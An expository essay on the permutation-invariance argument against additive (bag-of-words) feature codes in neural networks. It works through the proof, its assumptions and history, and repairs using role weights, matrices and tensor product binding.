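# What the permutation-invariance argument against additive feature codes establishes

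## The argument, its proof and its assumptions

Neural networks represent what they process as vectors, which are lists of numbers. On one simple account, a network represents a sentence by adding up one vector for each word. The permutation-invariance argument is an objection to that account. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, and the order in which vectors are added doesn't change their sum. Both sentences therefore get the same vector, and no later computation on that vector can recover who chased whom.

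The objection bears on much current research into the inner workings of language models, in which researchers look for feature vectors. A feature vector is the direction in a network's activation space (the space of its internal vectors) that represents one concept, such as "cats". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as such directions and represent an input as a weighted sum of them. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the sum as x = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, where each v is a feature vector of length one and each a is how strongly that feature is present. Any representation of this form is an additive feature code.

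The hypothesis has a record of useful results. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that it unifies, including linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors) and sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that learn a dictionary of feature vectors). The paper also mentions a well-known case in which researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, after which the network kept mentioning the bridge.

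A sentence conveys how its concepts are related as well as which concepts it contains. Cognitive scientists describe this structure in terms of fillers and roles. Fillers are the things in the structure, and roles are the parts they play. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" has the role of object. Binding means recording which filler has which role, or which features belong to the same object. The binding problem is the question of how a brain or an artificial network does this.

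### The proof

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the fillers of a structure, listed in order, and let e(x) be the feature vector for x. Define the code as

E(x₁, …, xₙ) = e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(xₙ).

The claim is that E is permutation-invariant, meaning that it has the same value for every ordering of its inputs. The proof uses only the fact that vector addition is commutative and associative. Swapping two neighbouring terms therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and a series of such swaps can produce any reordering.

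Let g be a readout, meaning any function that extracts an answer from the vector. Since E(cats, chase, dogs) = E(dogs, chase, cats), it follows that g(E(cats, chase, dogs)) = g(E(dogs, chase, cats)). This step assumes only that g is a function, with one output for each input, so g could be a weighted sum of coordinates, a lookup table or a very large neural network. If g draws its answer at random, each answer has the same probability for both sentences.

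Some numbers make this concrete. Take two-dimensional vectors, with e(cats) = (2, 1), e(chase) = (−1, 3) and e(dogs) = (1, −2). Then

- cats chase dogs: (2, 1) + (−1, 3) + (1, −2) = (2, 2)
- dogs chase cats: (1, −2) + (−1, 3) + (2, 1) = (2, 2)

A readout that identifies the chaser receives the same vector, (2, 2), for both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common, no readout can be right more than half the time. But if dogs are the chasers in nine cases out of ten, a readout that always outputs "dogs" is right nine times in ten. A good score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that the vector encodes the roles.

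A collision occurs when two structures with different meanings receive the same vector. The definition requires different meanings because permutation invariance is harmless where order makes no difference. A code for 4 + 7 loses nothing if it also serves for 7 + 4. McCoy and colleagues collect cases where order does matter, such as 4 − 7, "if P then Q", and a line of computer code that joins one string to another. The code still keeps some information about the sentence. "Dogs chase dogs" gets a different vector, (1, −1), because it contains "dogs" twice and "cats" not at all. An equally weighted sum like this one is a bag-of-words code, which records what is present and how often, but not how it is arranged.

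### What the proof uses

The proof is so short that its assumptions are easy to pass over. There are four:

1. Later computation receives only this one vector.
2. Each term is role-neutral, so that "cats" contributes the same vector as subject and as object.
3. The weights in the sum do not depend on role.
4. Nothing else in the vector depends on the arrangement.

If any one of these assumptions fails, it can be possible to distinguish the two sentences. Suppose the network adds up its words from left to right and a later stage can read the running totals. For "cats chase dogs" these are (2, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2); for "dogs chase cats" they are (1, −2), (0, 1) and (2, 2). Only the final totals agree. The theorem is about a single vector, so it doesn't apply to a system that keeps several vectors or can still access its input.

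The proof still works if each word has a fixed weight, such as a higher one for rare words, because that weight can be multiplied into the word's feature vector. McCoy and colleagues use an unweighted sum because a concept in their settings is either fully present or fully absent, but the argument doesn't depend on that choice. The proof no longer applies if a word's weight depends on its role. Doubling the subject's weight in the example gives (4, 3) for "cats chase dogs" and (3, 0) for "dogs chase cats", so the two sentences no longer have the same code.

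Adding the same constant to every sentence's vector does not affect the argument. But if the code has a third coordinate that equals 1 when the subject comes before the object in the alphabet and 0 otherwise, the vectors are (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 0). This code is contrived, but it shows that a vector can contain a perfect bag-of-words sum and still distinguish the two sentences because of something else it contains.

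Role-neutrality is the most problematic assumption, because the linear representation hypothesis does not include it. The hypothesis does not specify which concepts get directions, so a network could have one feature vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". A sum of such role-specific features would satisfy the hypothesis and still give the two sentences different vectors. The theorem therefore refutes the hypothesis only when combined with the further claim that the features are role-neutral and that nothing else marks the roles.

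McCoy and colleagues grant this in a footnote. They think it unlikely that language models work that way, because a model would have to learn an independent vector for every combination of word and position, and their own experiments suggest that models combine words and positions systematically. The number of vectors alone seems less than decisive. Representing 50,000 words in ten roles takes 500,000 feature vectors, which is a lot, but the total grows only as the number of words times the number of roles. The argument is stronger for nested sentences, where the number of distinct positions grows quickly with depth.

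Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, raised an older objection that applies even to role-specific features. They considered a code that represents the belief that John loves Mary as the feature set John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient. This distinguishes it from the belief that Mary loves John. But the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally has the features John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient, and the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same six. The two beliefs have the same code because the role labels don't record which verb each agent or patient goes with.

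The repair is to use finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn estimate that the number of primitive features then approaches the number of sentences in the language. Unlike the number of word-role pairs, this number grows explosively. They add that even these features fail to distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Role-specific features therefore prevent collisions only between structures whose relevant differences the roles already encode.

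If a system reliably distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", then at least one of the theorem's four assumptions is false of it. Identifying which one requires empirical evidence about the system.

### What the proof does not use

The argument does not assume a linear readout, although this is often named as a premise. The proof covers every function g, not only the weighted sums of coordinates that a linear readout computes, so even a more powerful readout cannot distinguish two arrangements that have the same vector. This is useful in practice, because if any readout recovers the roles from the vector alone better than guessing allows, the two arrangements must have had different vectors. Linear readouts can also fail to distinguish some vectors that differ, but that is a separate limitation.

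The confusion is understandable, since the hypothesis and the readout are usually presented together. In the idealised setting that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, one estimates how strongly a feature is present by taking the inner product of the whole vector with that feature's vector. For the estimate to work, most features must be absent from any given input (sparsity) and the feature vectors must be nearly at right angles (near-orthogonality). The setting also allows superposition, in which a network has more features than dimensions. Sparsity, near-orthogonality and superposition all affect whether one can find out which features are in the sum, but the proof uses none of them.

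Two sentences can receive the same code even when the features are exactly orthogonal and there is no superposition. Suppose each word has its own dimension, with "cats" as (1, 0, 0), "chase" as (0, 1, 0) and "dogs" as (0, 0, 1). One can then read off without error which words occur, but "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to (1, 1, 1). Adding dimensions does not help, because the two sums remain equal in a space of any size.

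This loss of roles is different from the "superposition catastrophe", despite the similar name. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), a psychology paper, uses that phrase for the blend that results when a network activates several items at once and each item's code is spread over shared units, which makes it unclear which items are active. The paper reports that a recurrent network trained to hold several words at once over the same units developed units selective for single letters and words, and that the number of such units rose with the number of words it had to hold. Selective units are a sensible way to avoid ambiguous blends, but they don't prevent the loss of roles, since the code in the (1, 1, 1) example loses them even with one perfectly selective unit per word.

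Besides addition, the proof works for any way of combining the terms that ignores their order, such as averaging them or taking the largest value in each coordinate.

### Objects in a scene

The same algebra applies to pictures. Suppose a scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and its vector is e(red) + e(square) + e(blue) + e(circle). A scene with a blue square and a red circle has the same four terms and therefore the same vector, so the vector does not determine which shape is red. It loses the grouping of features into objects, whereas the sentence's vector lost grammatical roles. If "belongs to the first object" and "belongs to the second object" count as roles, the same proof applies under the same four assumptions. The collision requires at least two objects with features to exchange, so a single red square causes no difficulty.

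Frank Rosenblatt, who developed the perceptron, an early neural network, gave an example of this kind in 1961. Christoph von der Malsburg, a theorist of brain function, retold it in the 1990s in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. In his version, a visual system has four neurons. One responds to a triangle and one to a square, wherever the shape appears, while the other two respond to any object in the upper or lower half of the visual field, respectively. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. When a triangle is in the upper half and a square is in the lower half, all four neurons are active, so the output neuron fires incorrectly. A more complex output neuron could not distinguish the two arrangements either, because swapping the shapes leaves the same four neurons active.

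Von der Malsburg notes that people also make errors of this sort when they have too little time to look. This is some reason to think that the example is not just about a badly designed machine.

### What different authors have concluded from it

Everyone who has used the argument agrees on the algebra. They draw quite different conclusions from it, and some of these need much more support than the theorem provides.

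In the abstract of *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), von der Malsburg faults the standard picture of the brain for lacking any way to express relations between active cells, for instance that they represent parts of one object. In a later review, he traces the name "superposition catastrophe" to a chapter he published in 1987, and uses it for the fusing of several objects' features into "one indistinct whole". He proposed that the brain groups cells by timing, so that cells firing in synchrony, within fractions of a second, belong to the same group, and other groups fire at other times.

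In the terms used above, the pattern of firing over time carries information that a list of active cells leaves out. He also considered cells dedicated to particular combinations, but found them insufficient as a general solution because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons. The theorem supports his claim that something must do the binding, but it is not evidence for synchrony over other mechanisms. He conceded that the experimental evidence was compatible with synchrony but did not establish it, and that the limited bandwidth of neural signals restricts how much structure synchrony can express.

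Fodor and Pylyshyn drew the strongest conclusion. They argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple units. They held that the mind is not a connectionist network at the cognitive level, the level at which its states represent the world. A network might at most implement a classical system, one whose symbols have other symbols as parts. The collision is only one part of their case. Another is systematicity: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explain this by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts arranged differently. If "John as agent" and "John as patient" are unrelated primitives, there is no particular reason why a mind that has one should have the other.

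That is a serious objection to role-specific features, and it does not depend on counting them. But it relies on an empirical premise about minds, and the overall conclusion also assumes that networks have no better codes available. Fodor and Pylyshyn came close to stating this second premise when they remarked that, if there was another way to capture structured symbols in such an architecture, nobody had indicated how. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the critique assumes connectionists avoid structured representations, when many had been trying to build them.

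Paul Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gives a construction that answers the charge, though not by name, since the paper was written for a 1987 conference. The construction combines each filler with its role by a tensor product, which multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other, and then adds the results. If the role vectors are linearly independent and each role has a single filler, a simple operation recovers the filler of any role exactly. The final step is still a sum, but each term now depends on the filler's role, so the collision no longer occurs.

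This refutes the idea that addition in itself destroys structure. It did not end the dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had challenged connectionists to explain systematicity without merely implementing a classical architecture. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several proposed as answers and finds it generally unclear whether they meet that challenge.

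The restatements for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, have more limited aims. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck and a capybara. Adding a vector for each gives the same sum whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. They call this an "essential limitation" of summation and conclude that researchers need to find out how, or whether, networks combine features into relations. They do not claim that networks fail to do so, but they worry that a method that searches for individual features could turn up duplicates of one concept or miss relational information altogether. Their conclusion is the most modest of those drawn from the theorem, and it follows easily.

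McCoy and colleagues infer from "cats chase dogs" that an account of networks that handle structure successfully needs some way to indicate the position of each element. The theorem supports this inference, provided that "some way" includes separate vectors and role-specific features. They then go further and propose that ordinary networks arrive at representations with the form of Smolensky's tensor products without being designed to. The evidence for that proposal has to come from their experiments, because the collision between two three-word sentences rules out only one kind of code.

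## Averaged word vectors: what is lost and what survives

Some systems meet all four of the theorem's assumptions. They represent a text by the sum or average of fixed word vectors, using the same vector for a word wherever it appears. A well-known example is the deep averaging network, which Mohit Iyyer and colleagues proposed in 2015. It looks up a vector for each word, averages them, and passes the average through several further layers, which output an answer such as whether a film review is favourable. Such models did well for their simplicity. As Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, put it, models that consume only bag-of-words features have repeatedly surprised researchers by rivalling models that use syntax. (Averaging vectors that already depend on their context, as a transformer's do, gives a different kind of code.)

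An average of word vectors contains slightly less information than their sum. "Dogs chase cats" and the same sentence written twice have different sums but the same average, because the average depends only on the proportions of the words. The rest of this section is mostly about sums.

### How much order is lost

A list of the words in a text and their counts is enough to compute the sum, so the sum adds no information about order for someone who already has the list. The information the code loses equals the uncertainty about order that remains once the list is known. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

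Three different words have six possible orders, so the loss is at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. If a text has n words, and its different words occur n₁, n₂, …, nₖ times, the number of distinct orders is

n! / (n₁! × n₂! × … × nₖ!)

and the loss is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number. The division is there because exchanging two copies of the same word changes nothing.

| Words | Distinct orders | Maximum loss in bits |
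|---|---|---|
| cats, chase, dogs | 6 | 2.58 |
| dogs, chase, dogs | 3 | 1.58 |
| the, hungry, cat, chased, the, scared, mouse | 2,520 | 11.30 |
| ten different words | 3,628,800 | 21.79 |

The loss reaches the maximum only if every order is equally likely, and most of these orders aren't sentences. Take the seven words in the third row, which come from an example by Whitammer and colleagues. If the sentence must have the pattern "the [adjective] [noun] chased the [adjective] [noun]", only four orders remain, and the loss is at most 2 bits. One bit is needed to identify which animal did the chasing, and the other to identify which was hungry. Losing the second bit is the same kind of loss as with the red square and the blue circle.

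If only the subject and the object can change places, the loss is at most 1 bit. It is smaller when the words make one reading more likely. If one order has probability p and the other 1 − p, the loss is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). When dogs are the chasers in nine cases out of ten, the loss is 0.47 bits.

### Recovering the words and their counts

The sum can also preserve how many times each word occurs. If the word vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others, there is only one way to write a given sum as a combination of word vectors. The weights in that combination are the word counts, and a linear readout can recover them exactly.

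Linear independence requires at least as many dimensions as words, but the sum can determine the word counts without it. The three word vectors in the previous section's two-dimensional example are not independent, because e(cats) = 5e(chase) + 7e(dogs). A text consisting of "cats" alone therefore has the same sum as one with "chase" five times and "dogs" seven times. Whenever two texts with different counts have the same sum, their counts differ by a multiple of this substitution, so at least one of the texts has twelve or more words. If texts are limited to eleven words, the sum still determines all three counts.

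Realistic vocabularies have tens of thousands of words, but word vectors often have only a few hundred dimensions, so recovery relies on sparsity and on the inner products described in the previous section, where a high score indicates that a word is present. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, analysed this method for random vectors. Such vectors are only nearly at right angles, so every other word in the sum adds a little noise, called crosstalk, to the score. Retrieval succeeds when the correct word's score exceeds those of all its competitors. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

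Suppose each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a random vector of 300 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and we add up the vectors for a text of twelve different words. A word in the text scores 300 on average and an absent word scores 0, but the noise has a standard deviation of about 60. The highest-scoring absent word will typically score around 250. Some words in the text will score less than that, so the method will miss them. With 3,000 coordinates, the method works, because words in the text score about 3,000 and the highest-scoring absent word scores only about 800.

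Frady and colleagues put the capacity of such codes at about half a bit per coordinate, or 150 bits for 300 coordinates. Naming twelve words out of 50,000, in no particular order and with every word equally likely, takes about 158 bits. This is more than the capacity, which is consistent with the failure in the example. They also trained a network to optimise the representation, and it did no better than the random codes. Trained vectors for words with related meanings also tend to be similar, which makes those words easier to confuse.

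### What a sum can compute

A network that has the counts must still compute something from them. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved a theorem about what is possible in principle. It concerns functions of sets whose items come from a countable universe, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as words can. A function f of such sets is permutation-invariant if and only if one can write it as

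f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x))

where φ turns each item x in the set X into a number or vector, and ρ turns the sum into the answer. Apart from averaging where the theorem has a sum, a deep averaging network has this form. Its word vectors are φ and its further layers are ρ.

One half of the theorem repeats the permutation-invariance argument. The more surprising half is that every permutation-invariant function has this form. Zaheer and colleagues prove it by giving item c the value 4⁻ᶜ and adding the values of the items in the set. Written in base 4, the sum has a 1 in the place of every item present, so the set containing items 1 and 3 becomes 0.101. Different sets therefore have different sums, and ρ only has to map each sum to the right answer.

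This scheme assumes that no item occurs twice. Four copies of item 2 give 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, the same value as one copy of item 1. In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) allow for repeats by assigning a prime number to each item and adding the logarithms of those primes. If "cats" is 2, "chase" is 3 and "dogs" is 5, then "cats chase dogs" gives log 30 and "dogs chase dogs" gives log 75. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the sum determines all the word counts.

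Adding feature vectors can preserve everything about two numbers except their order. Let φ(x) = (x, x²). For 4 and 7, the sum φ(4) + φ(7) is (11, 65). This sum determines their product, (11² − 65)/2 = 28, even though the numbers were not multiplied before the addition. It also determines the size of their difference, √(2 × 65 − 11²) = 3, but not its sign, because the sum is the same whichever number comes first.

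With a suitable φ, then, only the arrangement of the words is lost. But a given set of word vectors may be a poor choice of φ. For instance, if two synonyms have the same vector, no readout can determine which of them the text used.

Ignoring order is an advantage when order is irrelevant to the task. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to sum lists of at most ten digits, then tested them on lists of up to a hundred. The network that ignored order stayed accurate on long lists much better than two kinds of recurrent network, which read the digits one at a time.

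Wagstaff and colleagues objected that the proof has little bearing on networks people can build. When the items are real numbers, encoding a whole set as one number requires a highly discontinuous φ, whereas neural networks approximate continuous functions. If φ and ρ must be continuous, a sum with M dimensions is enough to represent every continuous permutation-invariant function of up to M real numbers, but with fewer dimensions some of these functions cannot be represented.

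Their counterexample is the maximum. Suppose the sum determines the largest member of every set. Then two sets with the same sum must have the same largest member. Removing it from both leaves their sums equal, so the next-largest members must also match, and so on. The sum therefore determines the entire set, which no continuous map into fewer than M dimensions can do for M freely varying numbers.

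This limit applies to exact computation. Zaheer and colleagues show that a two-dimensional sum can approximate the maximum as closely as one likes. But *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) proves that some other functions cannot even be approximated closely when the dimension is too low. *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) reports that when each of N items is a vector with D coordinates, general constructions need a dimension that grows like Nᴰ, although one that grows like N × D is enough if some continuous function assigns a different number to each item.

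These dimension limits don't apply directly to words from a fixed vocabulary, because words are discrete. The practical obstacle is precision. With 50,000 words, the base-4 scheme needs numbers with 100,000 binary digits, and the slightest noise would corrupt them. This is why real systems spread the information over hundreds of dimensions.

Wagstaff and colleagues also trained networks to find the median of a set, varying the dimension of the sum. The number of dimensions needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the set, but stayed below the M that the theorem requires. They attribute this to the networks using regularities in the training data to estimate the median rather than compute it exactly. These regularities made up for information missing from the code, as regularities in language also do.

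### How often the words give away the roles

Anyone who knows that a sentence consists of "chef", "ate" and "soup" can guess who ate what. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often such guesses succeed. They took clauses with a subject, a verb and an object from ordinary text and removed the grammatical endings that would reveal the roles. They then showed people the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, and asked them to pick the noun that did the action. English speakers averaged between 88% and 90% accuracy in four versions of the experiment, each with 79 to 85 participants. In Russian, 79 speakers averaged 86.7%.

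When there are two possible answers, an error rate of 11% means that at most 0.50 bits of uncertainty remain on average. Discarding the order of subject and object therefore loses at most half a bit of information in a typical English clause of this kind, out of a possible one bit.

Accuracy varied widely between clauses. In the first English version, people were right more than 90% of the time on 71% of the clauses, but did consistently worse on a minority. Clauses with a living subject and a lifeless object, such as "guys cooked food", were the easiest. Those with a lifeless subject and a living object, such as "shops have owners", were the hardest. Clauses with two living participants were also hard, because many of them are reversible. For example, "Petrarch meets Laura" is as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch". In the English sample, about 10% of clauses had two living participants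 and about 5% had a lifeless subject with a living object. A bag-of-words code causes most of the confusion in this small fraction of the language, which includes much of what people say about each other.

Mahowald and colleagues then gave the task to small neural networks, using text in 30 languages. Each network received fixed word vectors for the verb and the two nouns, with the nouns in random order. Median accuracy was 87%, and accuracies ranged from 65% for one Chinese collection to 99% for a Hungarian one. The researchers suspect the low Chinese scores reflect poor word vectors. Unlike a sum, the input identified which word was the verb, but it gave the networks no other information about how the words were arranged.

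The networks did better in languages that mark case on nouns, averaging 89% compared with 82% elsewhere. A Russian noun can have one form as subject and another as object. If the two forms have separate vectors, those vectors carry role information, and a plain sum of them distinguishes a sentence from the one with its subject and object swapped. English pronouns also change form, so "she saw him" and "he saw her" contain different words. The experiments excluded clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of the original English sample. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that with those clauses included, English word order is redundant about 95% of the time.

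These figures are for a single question about short clauses. As Mahowald and colleagues point out, it would be harder to work out from an unordered list how all the parts of a long sentence fit together. But their participants saw none of the surrounding text, which often makes clear who did what.

Whitammer and colleagues tried to reconstruct whole sentences. Their program starts with the words in random order, cuts the sentence into pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the change if a language model assigns the result a higher probability. It often produces a reasonable sentence that differs slightly from the original. One original sentence described ibises probing mud for food, usually crustaceans, while the reconstruction had them looking for "mud crustaceans". On newspaper text, the language model assigned the reconstructions a slightly higher probability, on average, than the journalists'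 sentences.

They then applied this to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Shuffling the input words lowered the scores on nearly all the tasks. Having the program first infer an order from the shuffled words recovered most of the loss, and all of it on some tasks. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) cites other studies that also found order unnecessary for many such tests.

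This makes the success of averaging models less puzzling. People who see no word order can identify the subject 89% of the time, so a system that scores 89% on the same clauses may have no binding or other information about roles.

### Testing with reversed sentences

A fair test has to include sentences whose answers cannot be determined from their words without the word order. The cleanest way to do this is to use each set of words in two orders that have opposite correct answers. A readout that has only the bag-of-words sum then has an expected score of exactly 50%. The test is stricter if a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right. A readout with a fixed answer for each vector then scores zero, and one that answers at random gets at most a quarter of the pairs on average.

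Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, tested two transformer language models, BERT and GPT-2, on such pairs. They trained probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects to classify a noun's role from its vector. One probe used the models' fixed word vectors, and each of the others used the vectors from one layer. The paper calls a noun prototypical if the probe on fixed vectors classified its role correctly, as it would for "chef" as a subject.

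Probe accuracy was high at every layer for prototypical nouns, but only in the later layers for the others. Most nouns in ordinary text are prototypical, so average accuracy was also high at every layer and hid this difference. Non-prototypical nouns are defined as those whose fixed vectors gave the wrong classification, which partly explains the early failures. The improvement in later layers is therefore the more informative result.

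In a more direct test, Papadimitriou and colleagues automatically swapped subjects and objects, turning sentences like "The chef chopped the onion" into "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy. Since the words were the same, the difference in classification must have come from their order.

A probe could in principle pass this test by treating whichever noun comes first as the subject. To check, the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, which roughly preserves each word's position. Probes trained and tested on these sentences were close to chance on non-prototypical nouns, so rough position was not enough to explain the result.

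The choice of sentences also affects how to interpret a failure. People sometimes assume that someone who says "the bone chewed the dog" made a mistake, so a system that reports the dog as the chewer might have encoded the roles correctly and then switched them to fit the more plausible reading. "Ray helped Lu" and "Lu helped Ray" avoid this problem because both are plausible.

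## Sums whose terms carry a role

A sum of fixed word vectors loses the roles because "cats" contributes the same vector as subject and as object. The sum still loses the roles if we add a role vector to each word's vector, even though the terms then differ by role. For example, "cats" as subject would contribute e(cats) + p(subject).

Take the word vectors from the first example, (2, 1) for "cats", (−1, 3) for "chase" and (1, −2) for "dogs". Let the role vectors be (1, 0) for subject, (0, 1) for verb and (3, 1) for object. Then

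- cats chase dogs: (3, 1) + (−1, 4) + (4, −1) = (6, 4)
- dogs chase cats: (2, −2) + (−1, 4) + (5, 2) = (6, 4)

The total is the sum of the word vectors, (2, 2), plus the sum of the role vectors, (4, 2). Neither sum depends on which word has which role. The role vectors do record which roles the sentence fills, and a vector that contains only e(cats) + p(subject) can be unambiguous. The pairing of words with roles becomes ambiguous when two words share one sum. Position vectors can still be useful in transformers because each word there has its own vector.

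### The exact condition

To find out which repairs work, let φ(f, r) be the vector that filler f contributes in role r. The function φ can be anything at all, and the code is the sum of φ over the filler-role pairs in the structure. Suppose filler a has role r and filler b has role s. Swapping them changes only two terms, so the code before the swap minus the code after it is

D = φ(a, r) + φ(b, s) − φ(b, r) − φ(a, s).

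This is the mixed difference. The swap causes a collision exactly when D = 0.

D is zero for every pair of fillers and every pair of roles if and only if φ has the form

φ(f, r) = α(f) + β(r),

where α depends only on the filler and β only on the role. One direction is a matter of substitution: if φ has this form, every α and β in D appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the other direction, suppose D is always zero. Choose any reference filler f₀ and reference role r₀, and set a = f, b = f₀ and s = r₀. Then D = 0 rearranges to

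φ(f, r) = φ(f, r₀) + [φ(f₀, r) − φ(f₀, r₀)].

The first term on the right depends only on f and the bracket depends only on r, so we can take them as α(f) and β(r), which completes the proof.

The failed repair has this form, with word vectors for α and role vectors for β. It also shows that role-neutrality, as stated earlier, is a stronger assumption than the collision requires. Terms can change with the role and the code can still collide, if the role changes every filler's term by the same amount. The code avoids the collision only if moving from object to subject changes the term for "cats" differently from the term for "dogs", which statisticians call an interaction.

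A sum of φ(f, r) is still permutation-invariant in the sense that the order in which the pairs are added doesn't matter. But each pair includes a role, so (dogs, object) and (cats, subject) mean that cats chased dogs in either order. The code is a bag of pairs instead of a bag of words, so the theorem of Zaheer and colleagues about sets applies to the pairs. With a suitable φ, a readout can compute any function of the set of pairs from their sum.

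### Weights and matrices

The simplest repair that works multiplies each word's vector by a number that depends on its role, so φ(f, r) = c_r e(f). Writing a and b for the two fillers' vectors, we get

D = (c_r − c_s)(a − b),

which is non-zero whenever the weights differ and the vectors differ. Doubling the subject's weight earlier gave (4, 3) for "cats chase dogs" and (3, 0) for "dogs chase cats". Their difference, (1, 3), is e(cats) − e(dogs), as the formula requires.

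Decimal notation is a familiar code of this kind. The number 231 is 2 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 1 × 1, a weighted sum in which each digit's place sets its weight, so reordering the digits to 132 gives a different number.

The choice of weights matters, because passing the test for every swap doesn't rule out every collision. Suppose three places have weights 1, 2 and 3 instead of powers of ten. Swapping two different digits always changes the total, but moving all three can leave it the same. The digits 1, 3, 2 give 1 + 6 + 6 = 13, and the digits 2, 1, 3 give 2 + 2 + 9 = 13. Another problem is that the same numbers are also used to show how strongly a feature is present, so a large coefficient on "cats" could mean that cats are the subject or that the text is emphatically about cats.

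A matrix can do more than a weight, since it can turn a vector as well as stretch it. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this method as additive matrix binding. Each role has its own matrix A_r, the term is A_r e(f), and the mixed difference is

D = (A_r − A_s)(a − b).

For example, suppose the subject's matrix leaves a vector unchanged and the object's matrix swaps its two coordinates. If we ignore the verb, "cats" as subject and "dogs" as object give (2, 1) + (−2, 1) = (0, 2), while the reverse gives (1, −2) + (1, 2) = (2, 0). These codes differ, but with these matrices some pairs of words still collide. If "mice" has the vector (3, 2), then cats chasing mice gives (2, 1) + (2, 3) = (4, 4), and mice chasing cats gives (3, 2) + (1, 2) = (4, 4). They collide because the vectors for "cats" and "mice" differ by (1, 1), which stays the same when its coordinates are swapped. With large random matrices,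 such a collision is extremely unlikely for any particular pair of words.

Wattenberg and Viégas also explain how to read such a code. If the matrices are random and orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths and angles, Av and Bv will be nearly at right angles for any feature vector v. The inner product of the code with Av estimates how strongly the feature is present in the first role, and the inner product with Bv does the same for the second. Using roles increases crosstalk, because two roles double the number of possible features and a longer list of roles multiplies it further.

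A linear recurrent network uses matrix binding automatically. It reads one word at a time, multiplies its current state by a fixed matrix W, and adds the new word's vector. After three words, its state is

W² e(x₁) + W e(x₂) + e(x₃),

so the role matrices are powers of W. Swapping the first and third words changes the state by (W² − I)(a − b), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone. If W is itself the identity, the state is a plain sum.

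The matrix that swaps two coordinates worked above, but it also fails here. Swapping twice restores the original vector, so W² is the identity, and "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both end at (6, −2). An anticlockwise quarter-turn gives the two sentences different final states, (−4, −4) and (−2, 2), because two quarter-turns negate a vector.

Shrinking the state at each step also records order, but the record of early words fades. If W halves the state each time, the first word of a 21-word text ends up with a weight of about one millionth.

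### Tensor products

With matrices, D can vanish for some unlucky choice of fillers. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, analyses the tensor product construction, which has no such exceptions. The term f ⊗ r is a grid of numbers with one row for each coordinate of the filler, and the mixed difference factorises:

D = a ⊗ r + b ⊗ s − b ⊗ r − a ⊗ s = (a − b) ⊗ (r − s).

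A tensor product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so D is non-zero whenever the two fillers have different vectors and the two roles have different vectors.

Suppose the subject's vector is (1, 0) and the object's is (1, 1). Leaving out the verb keeps the grids to two rows and two columns. In the table, each pair of brackets is one row of a grid.

| Sentence | Subject's term | Object's term | Sum |
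|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (−2, −2) | (3, 1), (−1, −2) |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 0), (−2, 0) | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (3, 2), (−1, 1) |

To recover the subject, we need a vector u whose inner product is 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with the object's. One such vector is u = (1, −1). Its inner products with the rows of the first sum are 3 − 1 = 2 and −1 + 2 = 1, which give (2, 1), the vector for "cats". Applying the same u to the second sum gives (1, −2), the vector for "dogs". To recover the object, we use (0, 1) instead, which picks out the second column.

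Every step is a weighted sum of coordinates, so the readout is linear. Smolensky calls this procedure unbinding. Unbinding needs linearly independent role vectors, so adding a verb role would require a third dimension.

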